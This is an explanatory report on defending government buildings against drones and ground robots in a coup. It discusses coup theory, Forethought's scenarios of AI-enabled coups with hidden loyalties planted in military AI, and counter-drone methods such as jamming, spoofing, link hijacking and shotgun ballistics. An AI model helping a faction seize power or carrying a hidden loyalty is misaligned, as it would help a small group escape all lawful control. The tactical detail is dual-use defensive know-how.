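# Defences against drones and ground robots for guards and civilians facing a coup

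## Why does it matter whether guards and civilians can stop robots?

A coup is a sudden, illegal seizure of a country's government by a small group, most often a faction of the country's own armed forces. The plotters occupy a few buildings, detain or drive out the leaders, and broadcast that they have taken power. They have always needed soldiers to do this, but armed drones and ground robots (uncrewed machines that move on wheels, tracks or legs) could one day do much of it instead. The only people left to stop a coup would then be those physically in the way, namely loyalist guards (the police, soldiers and protective staff who defend the lawful government) and any civilians who came out into the street.

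Plotters attempted about ten coups a year worldwide during the Cold War, and around half succeeded, the political scientist Naunihal Singh told the podcast Democracy Paradox in *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022). The number of attempts has since fallen. Long-established democracies hardly ever suffer a successful coup, and Singh says scholars do not know why. Their governments may have more legitimacy, or their institutions may catch plots early. These countries also tend to be rich, which seems to lower the risk by itself. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies AI and coups at the research group Forethought, distinguishes military coups from slower "executive coups", in which an elected leader packs the courts and the legislature until nothing checks him. Guards would face drones and robots in a military coup, since an executive coup gives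 them little to defend against.

### How a small part of an army can win

Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed for *Seizing Power* (2014) said that their politics had little to do with the side they chose in a coup, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a 2017 review of the book by the historian Danny Orbach. Self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers pushed them towards whichever side looked likely to win. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He rejected two common views of coups, one that they are battles won by the stronger or more skilful side, and the other that they are a violent sort of election in which officers back the side they agree with.

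Game theorists call a coup a coordination game, because each player's best move depends on what they expect the others to do. Officers who dislike the president still obey in ordinary times, because they expect the rest of the army to arrest anyone who rebels. If they come to expect the rest of the army to follow the plotters, they join the plotters for the same reason. Either expectation sustains itself once enough people share it, and shifting an army from one to the other takes far fewer troops than fighting a war.

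Davidson gives an example on AXRP in which a rebel with a tenth of the army storms the main buildings, frightens the senior commanders into silence and broadcasts that the army supports him. Most of the other units may prefer the old government, but none of them knows that the others do. Asking around is dangerous, and nobody on the air contradicts the new leader. If those units had known that they agreed, they could have crushed him.

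Much of what plotters do on the day of a coup seems intended to make people expect it to succeed. Singh told the American radio programme On the Media, after the failed attempt in Turkey in July 2016, that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable". So plotters take the main broadcaster and claim to have won already. They take parliament, which has no tactical value, to show that they are in control. Some call the senior generals to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed, and watch whether anyone objects. Singh reads heavy violence as a sign that plotters are compensating for a weak position, since those in a strong one hardly need to shoot.

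In Niger's coup of July 2023, soldiers of the presidential guard moved against President Mohamed Bazoum. The next day the army command declared its support for them, saying that it wanted to avoid a "bloodbath", as The Kathmandu Post reported in *Niger's army command declares support for military coup* (2023). Everything said about loyalist guards assumes that they stay loyal, which these guards did not.

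High rank helps coup plotters because generals are best placed to shape what other officers believe. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* cites Singh's finding that almost 70 per cent of coups from the top of the army succeeded, compared with just over 40 per cent from the middle ranks and under 30 per cent from the bottom. In Ghana in April 1967, a few lieutenants with about 120 men killed the country's chief of defence staff, but their coup still failed. These figures do not cover people who own robots but hold no military rank. Such people could not summon the generals to a meeting, and would have to create the impression of victory by force or deception.

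Orbach accepts most of Singh's theory, but some of his objections are directly relevant to guards and civilians. Singh studied eight cases closely, seven of them in Ghana, and concluded that civilians hardly matter during a coup unless they can sway officers. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station and made their announcement, much as Singh would have recommended. But they had failed to kill President Erdoğan, who addressed the country through an aide's phone. Angry crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. Singh explains the failure more narrowly, by how the plotters handled broadcasting. They left the channel CNN Türk on the air long enough for Erdoğan to use it, and they had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement instead of having a general appear. On either account, seeing the president alive made it obvious to everyone that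 the coup had not yet won.

Guards can keep a president in that position. On 7 December 2025 soldiers in Benin attacked the residence of President Patrice Talon and claimed on state television to have removed him, according to International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025). The Republican Guard confronted the mutineers around the residence, where DW reported "violent clashes". Loyalist forces regained control the same day with the help of Nigerian air support and French intelligence, so the guards were only part of the reason the coup failed. Still, if Singh is right, guards in such a fight can succeed without destroying the attacking force, as long as they keep the leader alive and the result visibly open while the rest of the army chooses a side.

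### Machines in place of soldiers

In each of these coups, somebody first had to persuade some soldiers to act. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that requirement by providing machines that fully replace soldiers and obey one person. Soldiers in a mature democracy mostly will not help to overthrow it, and each expects the others to refuse, so a would-be plotter can hardly start recruiting. Plotters with such machines need only enough of them to start the coup, since a few battalions (units of some hundreds of soldiers each) have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening.

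The three describe four ways plotters could get such machines. A head of state could push for military robots that obey him personally. The head of an AI company could plant a hidden loyalty in the software that runs them. A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could seize them. Or plotters could secretly build their own force in automated factories, with no workers to raise the alarm. In an invented example of the last, the chief executive of an enormously rich AI company orders a robot workforce to make an army of tiny drones after the government tries to break up the company. The drones "neutralise" key officials, and thousands of them patrol the capital.

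All this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and robots that can do a soldier's whole job. Davidson and his colleagues say both were far beyond the systems of April 2025. A cruder force of machines steered by people over radio would need much less advanced technology, but the plotters would then need some of the helpers they hoped to do without.

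On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the host Rob Wiblin asked Davidson for the minimum set of robots that would allow a coup, and whether to picture millions of drones. Davidson thought it could be "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones", provided the AI was also very good at political strategy, including building alliances and making the force look stronger than it was. He reasoned that past plotters seized symbolic targets, arrested the politicians in power and prevented other forces from acting against them, without having to defeat the whole army. In its show notes for the episode, 80,000 Hours left out the condition and presented the figure as something that history suggests.

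Davidson reached that figure by judgement, not calculation, extrapolating to drones from historical precedents that involved battalions of people. Drones and soldiers are also not interchangeable. A platoon can search a building, arrest a minister and guard a corridor for a week. A flying drone can watch, threaten and kill, but it cannot handcuff anyone, and plotters who want to hold rooms as well as attack them would need ground robots or people.

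He also makes no allowance for losses. He assumes that the machines will reach their targets and keep working there, in front of armed guards and perhaps a crowd, until other units choose a side. The plotters need the machines to keep working to intimidate opponents as much as to seize targets. If guards are bringing down drones outside the presidential residence on live television, the plotters will find it harder to persuade a distant garrison that the coup has succeeded.

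Robots would make Singh's coordination game easier for the plotters in one respect. Robots under their control would not desert when news spread that the coup was failing, or respond to an appeal from the president. Orbach discusses two coups in which human soldiers were less dependable. In Tokyo in February 1936, young officers occupied large parts of the city centre with more than a thousand soldiers, who deserted once the army as a whole turned against the coup. In 1991, the Soviet junta called off its attack on parliament because it doubted that its troops would obey. Loyalists facing robots would have to disable, block or outlast them.

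Davidson expects obedient machines to weaken protest too, because human armies are very reluctant to fire on their own people and the machines would fire when ordered. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an internet forum, suggests that robot soldiers could free states from their dependence on popular support. One commenter replied that no number of robots can secure even a mine against a truly hostile population unless their owners are willing to kill or displace it. That argument is about the months and years after a coup, but guards and crowds would meet the machines in the first hours, when the plotters are still trying to look as if they have won.

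### The machines and what they depend on

The FPV ("first-person view") drone is the machine that plotters could most easily gather in large numbers. It is a small, fast aircraft, usually with four rotors, whose pilot sees through its camera. It usually carries an explosive charge and flies once, into its target. Larger drones include multi-rotor craft that drop bombs and return to reload, and winged craft that can fly hundreds of kilometres and dive on a fixed point.

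Wheeled and tracked ground robots, which military texts call uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), range from the size of a suitcase to that of a small car. In Ukraine they mostly haul supplies and bring back the wounded, but some carry a machine gun or a mine. Robot dogs walk on four legs and can climb stairs that most wheeled robots can't. Humanoids, which walk on two legs, appeal to plotters because architects design government buildings to suit human reach and hands, but they have also been used the least in combat. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid cost $18 an hour in early 2025, which mass production might bring below $1.

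Every one of these machines depends on four things, and every defence attacks at least one of them.

| The machine needs | In a flying drone | In a ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| Control: a link to an operator, or software that can act alone | Usually radio; some drones trail a thin cable instead | Usually radio, which walls and street corners weaken at ground level |
| Navigation and sensors | Cameras, a compass, often satellite positioning | Cameras, sometimes a laser scanner; satellite signals fade indoors |
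| An intact body able to move | Most four-rotor drones fall if they lose one propeller | Tolerates more damage, but a ditch or a staircase may stop it |
| Power | Drains all the time the drone is in the air; small drones often have less than half an hour | Often lasts for hours, and the robot can save it by standing still |

Jamming uses stronger radio noise to block a machine's control link or the satellite signal it steers by. Spoofing disrupts its navigation with false signals, such as a false satellite position. Shotguns, nets and interceptor drones (drones that ram, net or shoot down other drones) target the machine's body. A barricade stops it from moving without damaging it. Few defences target power directly, although a shut door can make a drone use up a good part of its battery by keeping it circling for ten minutes.

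The dependencies also explain why a defence can work on one machine and fail on another. Cutting the control link stops a drone that needs its pilot, but does much less to one whose software can finish the attack alone. How well almost every defence works therefore depends partly on how much the machine needs an operator.

### A reference case

In an invented example, plotters send 300 attack drones and 100 armed ground robots against six government buildings held by 200 loyalist guards. The numbers are only illustrative and are not predictions of what plotters would send or how many guards a real capital would have on duty.

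If both sides spread themselves evenly, about 33 guards at each building face 50 drones and 16 or 17 ground robots, or two machines per guard. But the plotters have no reason to spread their machines evenly. If they send everything against the president's residence, its 33 guards face 400 machines, or twelve per guard, while the guards at the other five buildings have nothing to shoot at. Military writers call it saturation when an attacker sends more machines at once than the defenders can engage in the time they have.

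The force of 400 machines in this case is only 4 per cent of Davidson's 10,000. If the guards destroyed nine machines in ten, 40 of the 400 would remain, or about seven at each building. With a force of 10,000, 1,000 would remain, or five for every guard, even if the guards had taken no losses.

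## How much can jamming and spoofing still stop?

One jammer can disrupt every radio-controlled drone within its range at once, which makes it attractive to 33 guards facing 50 drones. It needs neither a marksman nor ammunition. Jamming still defeats many of the cheapest drones, but since 2024 the Russian and Ukrainian armies have moved a growing share of their machines to control links that an ordinary jammer cannot disrupt, and plotters could buy the same equipment.

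### Two signals at one antenna

A drone's antenna picks up the operator's signal and a jammer's noise together, and the receiver must recover the commands from the mixture. In Laichter and Moroziuk's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares the operator's signal to a song playing from a speaker. He says the simplest way to drown it out is to bring a much larger speaker. If the listener can still make out the words, Secret plays a second rapper at the same speed, because interference that resembles the signal is harder to separate from it.

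What matters is how strong each signal is when it reaches the drone. Radio waves spread out as they travel, so at twice the distance the same power covers four times the area, and an antenna collects a quarter as much of it. In free space, with nothing in the way and similar antennas on both sides, the jammer's advantage is therefore

(jammer power ÷ operator power) × (operator distance ÷ jammer distance)²

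Suppose an operator 2 km from a drone transmits with 1 watt, and guards switch on a 10-watt jammer 200 m from the drone. The jammer has ten times the power at a tenth of the distance, so its advantage is 10 × 10², or 1,000 to 1. Engineers write this as 30 decibels (dB), on a scale where every 10 dB means another factor of ten. If the jammer is also 2 km from the drone, its advantage comes only from its greater power and falls to 10 to 1, or 10 dB.

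Many control links can survive some jamming. In spread-spectrum radio, the transmitter spreads each command over a much wider band than the command needs. The receiver reassembles the command using the same spreading pattern, and jamming that does not follow the pattern mostly averages out. A link with 20 dB of this protection works until the jamming is roughly 100 times stronger than the signal.

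| Distance from jammer to drone | Jammer's advantage | Link with 20 dB of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1,000 to 1 (30 dB) | Fails |
| About 630 m | 100 to 1 (20 dB) | On the edge |
| 2 km | 10 to 1 (10 dB) | Holds |

In a real attack, both distances change as the drone flies. If the jammer is at the target building and the operator stays 2 km from the building, the protected link fails when the drone is about 480 metres away from it. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers that distance in 16 seconds.

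How a drone responds to losing its signal depends on its programming. Some carry on, Laichter and Moroziuk report, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's soldiers have learned to exploit the second kind by jamming the drone until it turns round, stopping until it comes forward again, and repeating this until it runs out of fuel. Drones that carry on are a worse problem for guards than for soldiers in a moving truck, because a drone that holds its course may still hit a large, stationary government building.

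Cities also complicate the free-space formula. A drone that descends between buildings may lose sight of a distant operator while staying in full view of a jammer on the roof, which helps the guards. But a plotter might fly the drone from a rented flat across the square, whereas drone pilots in Ukraine usually stay some kilometres from the enemy's infantry. If the operator and the jammer are both 200 m from the drone, the advantage is 10 to 1 again and the protected link keeps working.

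### The picture as well as the commands

The command link runs from the operator to the drone, while the video link runs from the drone back to the operator's screen or goggles. A jammer therefore has to overpower the video at the operator's end. In the worked example, the guards' jammer is close to the drone but about 2 km from the operator. If the drone also transmits with 1 watt, the jammer's advantage over the video is only about 10 to 1, while its advantage over the commands is 1,000 to 1.

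The video link is still often more fragile than the command link. It carries far more data, which leaves less of the available band for protection against jamming, and the analogue video on many cheap FPV drones has hardly any protection. Losing either link can be enough to make an attack fail, because the pilot needs the command link to steer and the video to see where the drone is going.

Losing the video link is often enough to stop a ground robot. Lesia Bidochko, a researcher on Ukraine's drone economy, notes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) that a broken link can leave a robot stranded in a crater or on an exposed road. However, losing the link doesn't damage the robot itself. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot sent to fetch a wounded soldier briefly lost communications after an FPV drone struck it, and the soldier still got out alive. Guards who jam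 a gun-carrying robot in a courtyard would have to use the pause to disable it or block its way, since it could start moving again as soon as the link returned.

### Hopping, relays and satellites

Frequency hopping is a common way to protect a link. The operator's transmitter and the drone's receiver switch channels together many times a second, in an order unknown to outsiders. A jammer can cover all the channels at once, but must divide its power among them. Ten watts spread over 100 channels leaves a tenth of a watt in each, 20 dB less than on a single channel. The jammer can instead detect each hop and follow it, but only if it can respond before the next one.

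Naval Gazing's *Drone Countermeasures* (2025), a survey by a military blogger who disclaims specialist knowledge, rates jammers as extremely effective against civilian drones and less effective against radio links designed to resist jamming. This difference probably matters more in a coup than in Ukraine, because plotters in a hurry might buy drones from shops, while those with a factory or a friendly army unit could choose better radios.

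A relay shortens the distance between the transmitter and the attack drone. If a second drone carrying a 1-watt transmitter hovers 200 m from the attack drone and passes on the commands, the jammer's advantage at 200 m drops from 1,000 to 1 back to 10 to 1. The relay can also fly high enough to keep a line of sight over buildings. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) reports that Russian forces also use such repeaters to extend range, and that their winged Molniya drones reached an average of up to 50 km, whereas tactical FPV drones had typically reached 5 to 15 km. If one relay serves several attack drones, defenders can cut off commands to all of them by shooting it down.

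Satellite links were supposed to be even harder to jam. A terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, sends and receives in a narrow beam pointed at the sky, so jamming from the ground mostly arrives outside the beam. Hunder reported in *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* (2026) that Ukraine uses Starlink to fly most of its "mid-strike" drones, which hit targets dozens of kilometres behind the front.

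In 2026 Russia began jamming the Starlink satellites themselves with a system called Volna Kupol Garant. The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026) describes several trailers with dish antennas that point at a passing satellite and transmit noise on its receiving frequencies. The satellite then cannot pick up the much weaker signals from ordinary terminals on the ground. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said eight dishes were enough to destabilise Starlink over about 20 square kilometres.

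The system works at least some of the time. Ukrainian troops have acknowledged the interference, and a drone crew commander told Hunder that after his unit struck one of the jammers, the unit's Starlink drones "flew without problems". Ukraine had detected about ten jammers by July. Mukhina's *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers* (2026) puts the coverage of each at 25 square kilometres. In the same article, Beskrestnov said that by November Russia was fielding more of them and camouflaging them. That month Ukraine said it had hit another, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit a Russian Starlink jammer in occupied Donetsk Oblast* (2026).

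Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst, told The Insider that such a small area was no solution for Russia because Ukrainian drones could fly around it. His objection makes sense for a front hundreds of kilometres long but hardly applies to a presidential residence. Twenty square kilometres is a circle with a radius of 2.5 km, which would cover the government quarter of many capitals, and drones cannot fly around a jammer beside their target. Another analyst, Anton Zemlianyi, expects Russia to place the systems near critical sites for much the same reason.

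The trailers are not mobile, so the government would have to install them before anyone knew that a coup was coming. They also reveal their position whenever they transmit. Samuel Bendett of the American research organisation CNA called the system a "powerful beacon", and plotters could send their first drones at it.

A satellite company can achieve the same effect by switching off the plotters' accounts. Hunder notes that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has already cut Russian forces off from Starlink. This is easier than using a field of dishes, but the company must be able to tell which terminals belong to the plotters and be willing to act within hours. Neither is certain, especially if the plotters have allies at the company.

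The dependence can also hurt the defenders. In October 2026, during speed restrictions on Ukraine's military Starlink terminals, Ukraine's interception rate against Russian jet-powered drones fell slightly, from 77 to about 74 per cent, according to NV's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems*. The fall may have had other causes. SpaceX denied imposing any restrictions and blamed technical problems, according to Militarnyi's *SpaceX Cited Technical Reasons for Starshield Restrictions on Ukraine* (2026). Starlink is also no longer the only such network. Flynn's *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (2026) cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that Russia is already using its own network, Rassvet, for military communications over Ukraine.

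### Machines on a cable

The most thorough way to avoid jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass thread, thinner than fishing line, that unwinds behind it. Light in the thread carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator. Because this link uses no radio, jammers can't disrupt it, and receivers that search for drones by their radio emissions can't detect the drone.

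Armies have used wire-guided weapons for decades, but Ukraine was surprised when Russia began using fibre-optic drones on a large scale in 2024, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War reports that the drones' range grew from about 7 km in early spring 2025 to about 20 km that summer. They also appeared in forests where soldiers had felt safe because trees weakened the radio signals of earlier drones. City walls weaken radio too, so guards who rely on the streets around a ministry for protection could also be surprised.

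In Russia's Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops held territory until March 2025, fibre-optic drones contributed to Ukraine losing 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Jamming could not stop these drones, which attacked the vehicles along the supply roads.

Sources disagree about how common cable-guided drones have become. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cables guide 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts the share at 32 per cent for Ukraine as a whole and 24 per cent for Russia. The two Ukrainian figures are compatible, since the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces and StrategyPage's estimate is some months older. The Kyiv Independent, however, contradicts StrategyPage's ranking, describing Ukraine as far less reliant on cable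 than Russia. It also reports that the price of a 50 km spool has risen about eightfold, which makes mass use harder.

Either share would leave guards in the reference case with a serious problem, even if their jammers stopped every radio-controlled drone and none of the others. If 32 per cent of the 300 drones are controlled by cable, 96 would remain, or 16 for each building. At 70 per cent, 210 would remain, which is 35 for each building and slightly more than one per guard.

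Fibre-optic cables have their own problems, most of which are worse on the ground than in the air. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology incubator, tested seven models of fibre-optic ground robot in spring 2025. Euromaidan Press' *TWZ*, a summary of reporting by the website The War Zone, says that the robots withstood jamming but stalled when their cables caught on debris and vegetation. A flying drone lays its cable over most obstacles, while a ground robot drags or lays it among rocks, grass and the wheels of other robots. Brave1 considered cables less suitable for supply runs, where robots go back and forth along one route and their cables can interfere with each other. It was developing the fibre-optic models for one-way attacks and other high-risk combat, and plotters would use them for the same purposes.

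The tests took place early in the technology's development and provide little evidence of how often a cable would snag in a paved city. Streets have less undergrowth, but they have corners, railings, parked cars and doors that close, and stairwells would be awkward too. The plotters might also lose more cables if they flew many drones at once, because drones can cut each other's cables when they cross, as a Ukrainian robot company commander says in Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025). Three hundred drones converging on one residence would trail up to 300 cables through the same few streets.

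Most such systems therefore carry a backup radio, according to the same article. Jamming can still be worth doing against a machine controlled by cable, since the radio may be its only remaining link if the cable breaks.

### What RAND's wargame showed

Before the war in Ukraine provided real cases, one of the best-known studies of armed ground robots under jamming used a tabletop wargame. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, adapted a commercial game for *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In the game, set in the Baltic states in the 2030s, an American company (roughly a hundred soldiers) with robotic combat vehicles attacked a Russian company defending a concealed position. The participants played it twice, once with remotely controlled robots and once with robots that could move, find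 targets and fire without an operator.

Under the wargame's rules, a control vehicle needed a direct line of sight to its robots, could steer only two of them, and lost control whenever the enemy jammed, so the Americans could not mass their robots against one position, as MilitarySpot's *Bringing Robotic Warfare Into Combat Formations* (2021) explains. Tarraf and colleagues concluded that remotely operated robots had distinct disadvantages compared with both crewed and fully autonomous vehicles, and that an enemy could easily exploit them. Players mostly used the robots as armed scouts, and often explicitly as bait. The defenders could also ignore the robots and attack their operators, since destroying the control vehicles effectively disabled the robots, as Keller pointed out in *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are* (2021).

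The game does not show how often jamming works, because its designers decided that in advance. Jamming always broke the link in the first play, and the autonomous vehicles in the second always did what the players wanted. Cory Wallace and Kevin Mills, who worked on robotic vehicles for the US Army, called the outcome a foregone conclusion in the MilitarySpot article. They had a stake in the matter, since they were arguing that the army should introduce remote-controlled robots without waiting for autonomy, but they seem to be right on this point. The game was also played only twice.

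By 2026 jamming no longer necessarily ended control of robots in the better-equipped units. Bidochko reports that Ukrainian robot crews switch between radio, Starlink, cable and airborne relays depending on distance, terrain and jamming. Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August 2026, in a war where both sides jam heavily, but most of those missions delivered supplies or evacuated casualties. In one brigade with a battalion of ground robots, combat made up only 2 per cent of the robots' tasks. Fighting through a building is a different job from driving along a known route, and Bidochko judges that assaults need more resilient communications and more autonomy than the robots have.

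Two of the game's other assumptions have held up better. Armed robots still need a good video link, and Starlink's upload capacity is often too small for a continuous stream from a combat robot, even without jamming. Operators are also scarce, and each extra machine generally needs another person. The head of a Ukrainian robotics company, cited by Bidochko, estimated that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat were truly autonomous. Under RAND's rule, the 100 ground robots in the reference case would need 50 control vehicles, all within sight of the robots. Modern links would let the operators sit farther away, but loyalists who found the operators could still stop the robots.

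### False positions and false commands

Satellite positioning is easy to spoof. A receiver works out its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint after travelling some 20,000 km. Civilian signals follow a published format, and many receivers cannot check who sent them, so a nearby transmitter can imitate a consistent set at slightly greater strength. Once the receiver locks on to the imitations, it calculates a false position, and the autopilot steers the drone towards the wrong place.

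Interfering with navigation works best against long-range winged drones that fly to a fixed point without a pilot watching. Ukraine surrounds Kyiv with equipment that does this, as one layer of an air defence that also shoots drones down. Maps that Secret showed to Laichter and Moroziuk suggest that Russian drones began to avoid his unit's position after it deployed such a system. The detour reduces the drones' effective range, but they may still reach their targets.

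An FPV pilot who can see the target through the camera does not need satellite positioning. Ground robots inside a building cannot receive it anyway. Some drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, as Russia's Chernika-2 reportedly does, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Military receivers may use encrypted satellite signals that are much harder to imitate. A drone launched from a few streets away has little time to drift off course, so its motion sensors alone might bring it close enough to hit a ministry.

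A more ambitious method is to take over the control link by sending commands that the drone accepts as its operator's. The defender can then tell it to land, turn away or disconnect. Secret's unit did this for a time with a command to reconnect to the operator. The drone disconnected from its original controller, failed to find it again and fell to the ground.

To do this, defenders must recognise the signal, know the format of its commands and pass whatever check the drone makes on the sender. *Analysis of the power of drones and limitations of the anti-drone solutions* (Chaari, 2025) describes the simplest check, called binding, in which a receiver obeys only the transmitter it has been paired with. A skilled impostor may still be able to imitate that transmitter, but strong encryption makes this much harder. Imitation also fails against a drone controlled through a cable, and against a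 home-made control system that nobody on the defenders' side has studied. Secret expects his soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals and test replies to them on their own, but few palace guards have people on duty at night who can do this.

Defenders might also be able to hack commercial robots. Security researchers have published serious flaws in robot dogs and humanoids, including some that would let an outsider take control of a machine. If plotters bought a hundred robots of the same vulnerable model, one flaw might affect all of them, which would be an advantage over shotguns. But the defenders would need to have found the flaw and prepared a way to use it before the coup, and the plotters could remove it with a software update or disconnect the vulnerable part. Plotters with better hackers could also use the same kind of flaw against the government's own protective robots. Guards would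 be unwise to rely on hacking, though a government's technical agencies might reasonably study the models on sale in their country.

Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary" in electronic warfare. In Ukraine, both sides get repeated chances to learn as each counters the other's measures. Guards facing a coup would probably get only one chance, on a day the plotters chose, and the plotters might already have tested their radios against the guards' model of jammer.

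### The defenders' own radios

Jamming disrupts everyone who uses the same frequencies. Many commercial drones use the same ones as Wi-Fi, and makers who want to avoid jamming move their drones to other frequencies. Defenders who jam those as well are more likely to disrupt phones and police radios. Naval Gazing calls jamming standard on the battlefield but a poor first choice for defending the White House, partly for this reason. Legal limits on who may use a jammer in peacetime are a separate obstacle.

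During a coup, losing phone service could do more harm than a drone breaking a window. If guards had jammed the mobile network around Erdoğan in 2016 to keep drones away, they would have blocked his address by phone and helped the plotters. Civilians in the street also use phones to find out where to go and to film what the drones and robots are doing.

Guards can limit the damage by jamming only the frequencies on which they detect drones, pointing the antenna away from the building, and transmitting only during an attack. This takes equipment and trained operators. An officer, Ihor Shutyi, recalled in Euromaidan Press that when one Ukrainian brigade received its first jammers, around September 2023, infantry commanders "saw no use for them" and passed most of them to reconnaissance platoons. The commanders didn't want to manage the extra equipment or assign people to it. Their attitude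 began to change in December, after Russian FPV drones started attacking relentlessly and 11 of them struck a single position. A guard unit that has never faced an attack drone has even less reason to practise using jammers.

American units prepare for jamming by ranking their networks as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. Breaking Defense (2026) describes junior leaders deciding for themselves when to switch to the next network. A similar plan would suit palace guards, who could agree beforehand which posts they will hold and what they will do if every radio fails.

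The guards would need a landline or wired internet connection out of the building even if they never used a jammer, because the plotters may use one. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces jam Ukrainian drones while attacking with fibre-optic ones, which the jamming does not affect. They also use fibre-optic drones to destroy Ukrainian jammers before sending in other drones. Plotters who combined jamming with fibre-optic control could cut off the guards, the president's phone and the crowd outside while keeping control of their own machines. A wired connection would keep working under jamming from either side, unless someone cut it.

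## How well do shotguns and interceptor drones work against flying drones?

Shotguns bring down FPV drones reliably to about 40 or 50 m, and somewhat farther with expensive ammunition, but at those distances the shooter has about a second to fire. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable can't be jammed, but it still falls if a motor breaks or its battery catches fire. It is also easier to shoot than a radio-controlled drone because it is usually larger and slower, according to the shotgun blog Rem870, whose author trains Ukrainian troops to shoot at drones. Interceptor drones reach much farther than shotguns, but most of their reported successes are against bigger machines that defenders can see coming from far away.

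### Pellets and bullets

A small drone is hard to hit with a rifle because it is only about 30 cm across, much of that is empty space between its arms, and it may be moving as fast as a car on a motorway. According to Militarnyi's *On Ukraine's 5.56 mm Anti-Drone Cartridge*, a Ukrainian shooter who had brought down more than one FPV drone with a special multi-projectile rifle round had never brought down a fast or manoeuvring one with ordinary bullets. A shotgun fires dozens or hundreds of pellets at once, so the shooter can aim slightly wrong and still hit.

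The spread of the pellets makes up for poor aim, but it also limits the range. Suppose a cartridge's 350 pellets spread over a circle 1 m wide at some distance, and the solid parts of the drone cover 300 square centimetres of that circle. About 13 pellets will hit the drone. At twice the distance, the circle is 2 m wide and has four times the area, so only about three will.

Those three will also hit less hard, because small pellets lose speed quickly in air. Rem870 gives these energies for a single pellet 3 mm wide:

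| Pellet material | Energy at 50 m | Energy at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1.85 joules | 0.30 joules |
| Lead | 4.66 joules | 1.31 joules |
| Tungsten alloy | 12.02 joules | 5.44 joules |

Bigger pellets keep their energy for longer, but fewer of them fit in a cartridge. A 36-gram load of lead holds about 141 pellets of 3.5 mm or 56 of 4.75 mm. Tungsten alloy is much denser than lead, so small pellets made of it lose less energy, though the cartridges can cost up to 15 times as much as ordinary ones.

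Pellets need this energy because FPV drones are based on racing drones, which are built to survive frequent crashes. A pellet can shatter the brittle plastic propeller of a shop-bought camera drone, but it may only punch a hole in an FPV drone's tougher propeller, and the pilot can then give that motor more power and fly on. Paul Bradley, a ballistician, explains this in Calibre Defence's *Countering FPVs* and adds that a drone in the air moves when a pellet hits it, which wastes part of the pellet's energy.

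### About one second

A drone approaching at 100 km/h covers 28 m every second, so it goes from 50 m away to 10 m away in 1.4 seconds. Reardon, in *Small-arms ammunition makers adapt more rounds to shoot down UAVs*, says FPV drones can exceed 140 km/h, and at 140 km/h the same distance takes 1.0 second. Reardon estimates that a shooter has between one and ten seconds in total to fire.

Ten metres is too close to stop a drone that carries explosives. Rem870 found that even a badly damaged drone can travel another 15 to 20 m on its momentum. If the shooter needs to hit it at least 20 m away, they have 1.1 seconds to fire as it flies from 50 m to 20 m at 100 km/h, or 0.8 seconds at 140 km/h. That is enough for one or two aimed shots if the gun is already at the shoulder.

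A drone flying straight at the shooter hardly moves across the line of sight, so the shooter can aim almost directly at it. A drone crossing in front is harder to hit because it moves about 3 m in the little over a tenth of a second that the pellets take to travel 40 m. The shooter must therefore fire about 3 m ahead of it, and a circle of pellets 1 m wide is too small to make up for not doing so. For this reason, the Czech University of Defence simulation in *Analysis of the Influence of Selected Parameters on the Success Rate* (Pemčák, Blaha and colleagues, 2026) treats errors in this lead separately from errors in aim.

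Shooters sometimes have more time in real attacks, because FPV drones may circle, search or slow down to line up on a target. Rem870 says these are the best moments to shoot. Around a ministry, though, a drone can come over the roof across the street and be within 30 m when a guard first sees it.

### What the firing tests found

In late November 2024 the Swedish ammunition maker Norma tested its tungsten anti-drone cartridge, AD-LER, on ten FPV drones built to resemble those used in Ukraine. Aaron Heading, an Olympic trap shooter, fired at them as they flew various attack patterns. Bradley, who works for the company that sells the cartridge, told Calibre Defence that nine came down at distances of 30 to 60 m, typically within three shots and sometimes after one. Norma also compared three pellet sizes. The smallest gave the best chance of a hit but was poor at bringing drones down, and the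 middle size offered the best balance.

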